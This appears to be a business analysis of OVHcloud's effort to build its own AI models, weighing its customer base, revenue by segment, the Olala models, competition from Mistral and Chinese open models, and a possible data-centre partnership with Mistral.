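Version 1.1 does not seem to have appeared yet, but the deadline is almost four weeks away. It is a modest step, because the team can extend the context window by continuing to train the existing model on longer texts, and 100 billion more tokens would be only 1 per cent of a pre-training run of 10 trillion. A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter to customers, but a delay of six months would suggest that the design has trouble with long texts or that the team is too small for its plans.

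Klaba's dates have been inconsistent before. On 20 October, Reuters reported that he expected OVHcloud's first AI model in early 2027, while the French newspaper La Tribune reported that he would publish a first version in late November. EconoTimes noted that the company's results did not explain the difference. The November date was right for Olala mini. Klaba may have meant a larger or more finished model when he spoke to Reuters, but Reuters described a mixture of experts, which also fits Olala mini.

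Version 2.0 will be the main test of whether OVHcloud can compete with Mistral. OVHcloud wants to specialise it in three areas, starting with AI agents for businesses, and Rakt reported a planned size of at least 100 billion parameters. It is unclear whether every specialised model will be that large. OVHcloud could train one large base model and fine-tune it for each area, which would be much cheaper than pre-training three models.

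Even at 100 billion parameters, the model would be a tenth the size of Large 4. Specialising is a sensible response, because a model for office tasks doesn't have to beat Mistral's at everything. But according to LeMagIT, the laboratory wants to offer an alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic's Mythos, and a model of this size is very unlikely to be one.

### What existing customers are worth

The best argument for OVHcloud is that it already serves the customers it wants to sell models to. They pay it a monthly bill, and many of them keep their data on its servers. A small firm among them that wants a model to answer its email would only have to switch on another service. Mistral would have to find that firm and win its trust, which could easily cost more than the firm would ever pay it.

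The accounts give this argument some support. Begeek carried a breakdown of last year's revenue by type of customer:

| Type of customer | Revenue in million euros | Share | Comparable growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Starters, such as individuals, very small firms and developers | 564 | 49% | 5.4% |
| Digital Scalers, which OVHcloud approaches by industry | 359 | 31% | 12.4% |
| Corporates | 222 | 19% | 2.6% |

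Half of OVHcloud's revenue comes from small customers, and Mistral's plan for multi-year commitments is not meant for customers of that kind. OVHcloud also seems able to sell more to customers it already has, since it credits such sales with part of its fast growth among Digital Scalers.

But small customers spend little. The average across all 1.7 million customers is about 670 euros a year. Large companies, which are more likely to pay for a specialised model and the experts to install it, bring in less than a fifth of revenue, and that segment grew most slowly. OVHcloud's existing customers are therefore an advantage in selling cheap services to many people, but much less of one in selling to large companies such as ASML and CMA CGM, which are Mistral customers.

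OVHcloud's customers are fairly loyal, but they can leave. The Next Web (2026) reported that OVHcloud lost private cloud customers after the American company Broadcom raised the price of VMware, software that divides one server among many users. In web hosting, existing customers spent only 2 per cent more than a year earlier. Nothing suggests that customers would accept a weak model just because it came with their server.

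A company that runs data centres learns how to buy hardware cheaply, keep it working and fill it with customers, but not which texts to train a model on or how to stop a large training run from failing. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, could easily have paid for their own training runs, yet Amazon invested billions in Anthropic and Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI. Google is a leader in both cloud computing and AI models, but it had a strong AI research laboratory long before its cloud business was large.

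OVHcloud reasonably tried to solve this problem by buying a laboratory, but the laboratory still has a short track record. On Hugging Face, OVHaiLLM offers two older finance models, Llama-Open-Finance-8B and Qwen-Open-Finance-R-8B. Judging by their names, the team adapted them from models by Meta and Alibaba. The site showed nearly 2,000 downloads for the first and 333 for the second. Dragon-3B-Base-alpha and Olala mini are better evidence of skill in pre-training, but Mistral has been releasing its own models since 2023.

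Mistral has the opposite problem, since a company can be good at training models without knowing how to run a gigawatt of data centres. But it has the money to hire experienced people and rent buildings. Its move looks easier to accomplish with money than OVHcloud's, which depends on a few researchers whom richer companies would like to employ.

OVHcloud's customer base would help it sell any good model, including one trained by another company. That makes the customer base a much stronger reason to expect growth in its hosted AI services than to expect its laboratory to succeed.

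### Cheap Chinese models

Both companies also compete with Chinese developers that give away strong models. Mistral has decided to sell access to one of these models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the first offered under an August plan that opened its platform to other developers' open models. Mistral presents this as giving customers a choice, and is probably also admitting that some would otherwise go elsewhere for a model that suits them better.

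OVHcloud's hosting business can profit from these models, but they are a serious problem for its laboratory. Version 2.0 will have to be better than free models of similar size to attract users who don't care where a model was trained.

Some customers, such as government ministries, might refuse a Chinese model even on a French server, for fear that its developer has built in political bias or a hidden weakness. This leaves a market for European models that cost the same and are somewhat worse. Mistral is the obvious supplier, so OVHcloud would have to offer something Mistral doesn't, such as a model that runs well on very modest machines.

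Olala mini is better placed to compete with Chinese models than a larger model would be. When the weights are free, users pay only for computing, and a small, efficient model can be cheaper to run than a stronger Chinese one. But Chinese developers also publish small models, including Alibaba's Qwen family, so OVHcloud will have to keep improving its own to maintain that advantage.

### Competitors that could also be partners

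OVHcloud can earn money from AI without beating Mistral. If the licence for Large 4 allows commercial hosting, OVHcloud can offer the model on its own servers, so customers who need more than Olala mini would not have to leave. Mistral would gain users for its models, although it might earn nothing from them directly. It already sells its models through partners and said in August that it would continue.

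The companies could also help each other with data centres. Mistral needs sites with enough electricity, and a new grid connection can take years. OVHcloud has 110 MW connected and available at its existing sites, enough for about 55,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. Buying that many chips itself would cost OVHcloud 1.65 billion euros at the price assumed above, more than four years of its capital spending.

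If Mistral bought the chips and rented the space, it could have up to 11 per cent of its planned gigawatt without waiting for new sites. OVHcloud would earn rent from space that it can't afford to fill with AI chips soon. But the spare capacity may be spread over many buildings and designed for ordinary servers, which produce less heat than AI chips. Mistral might also hesitate to depend on a company that wants to take its customers.

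OVHcloud has no role in Mistral's August plan, and Klaba has presented his company as a developer in its own right. But OVHcloud has electricity it lacks the money to use, while Mistral has money but too few data centres. OVHcloud would almost certainly lose a race to train the largest model, and a rental agreement would suit both companies better.
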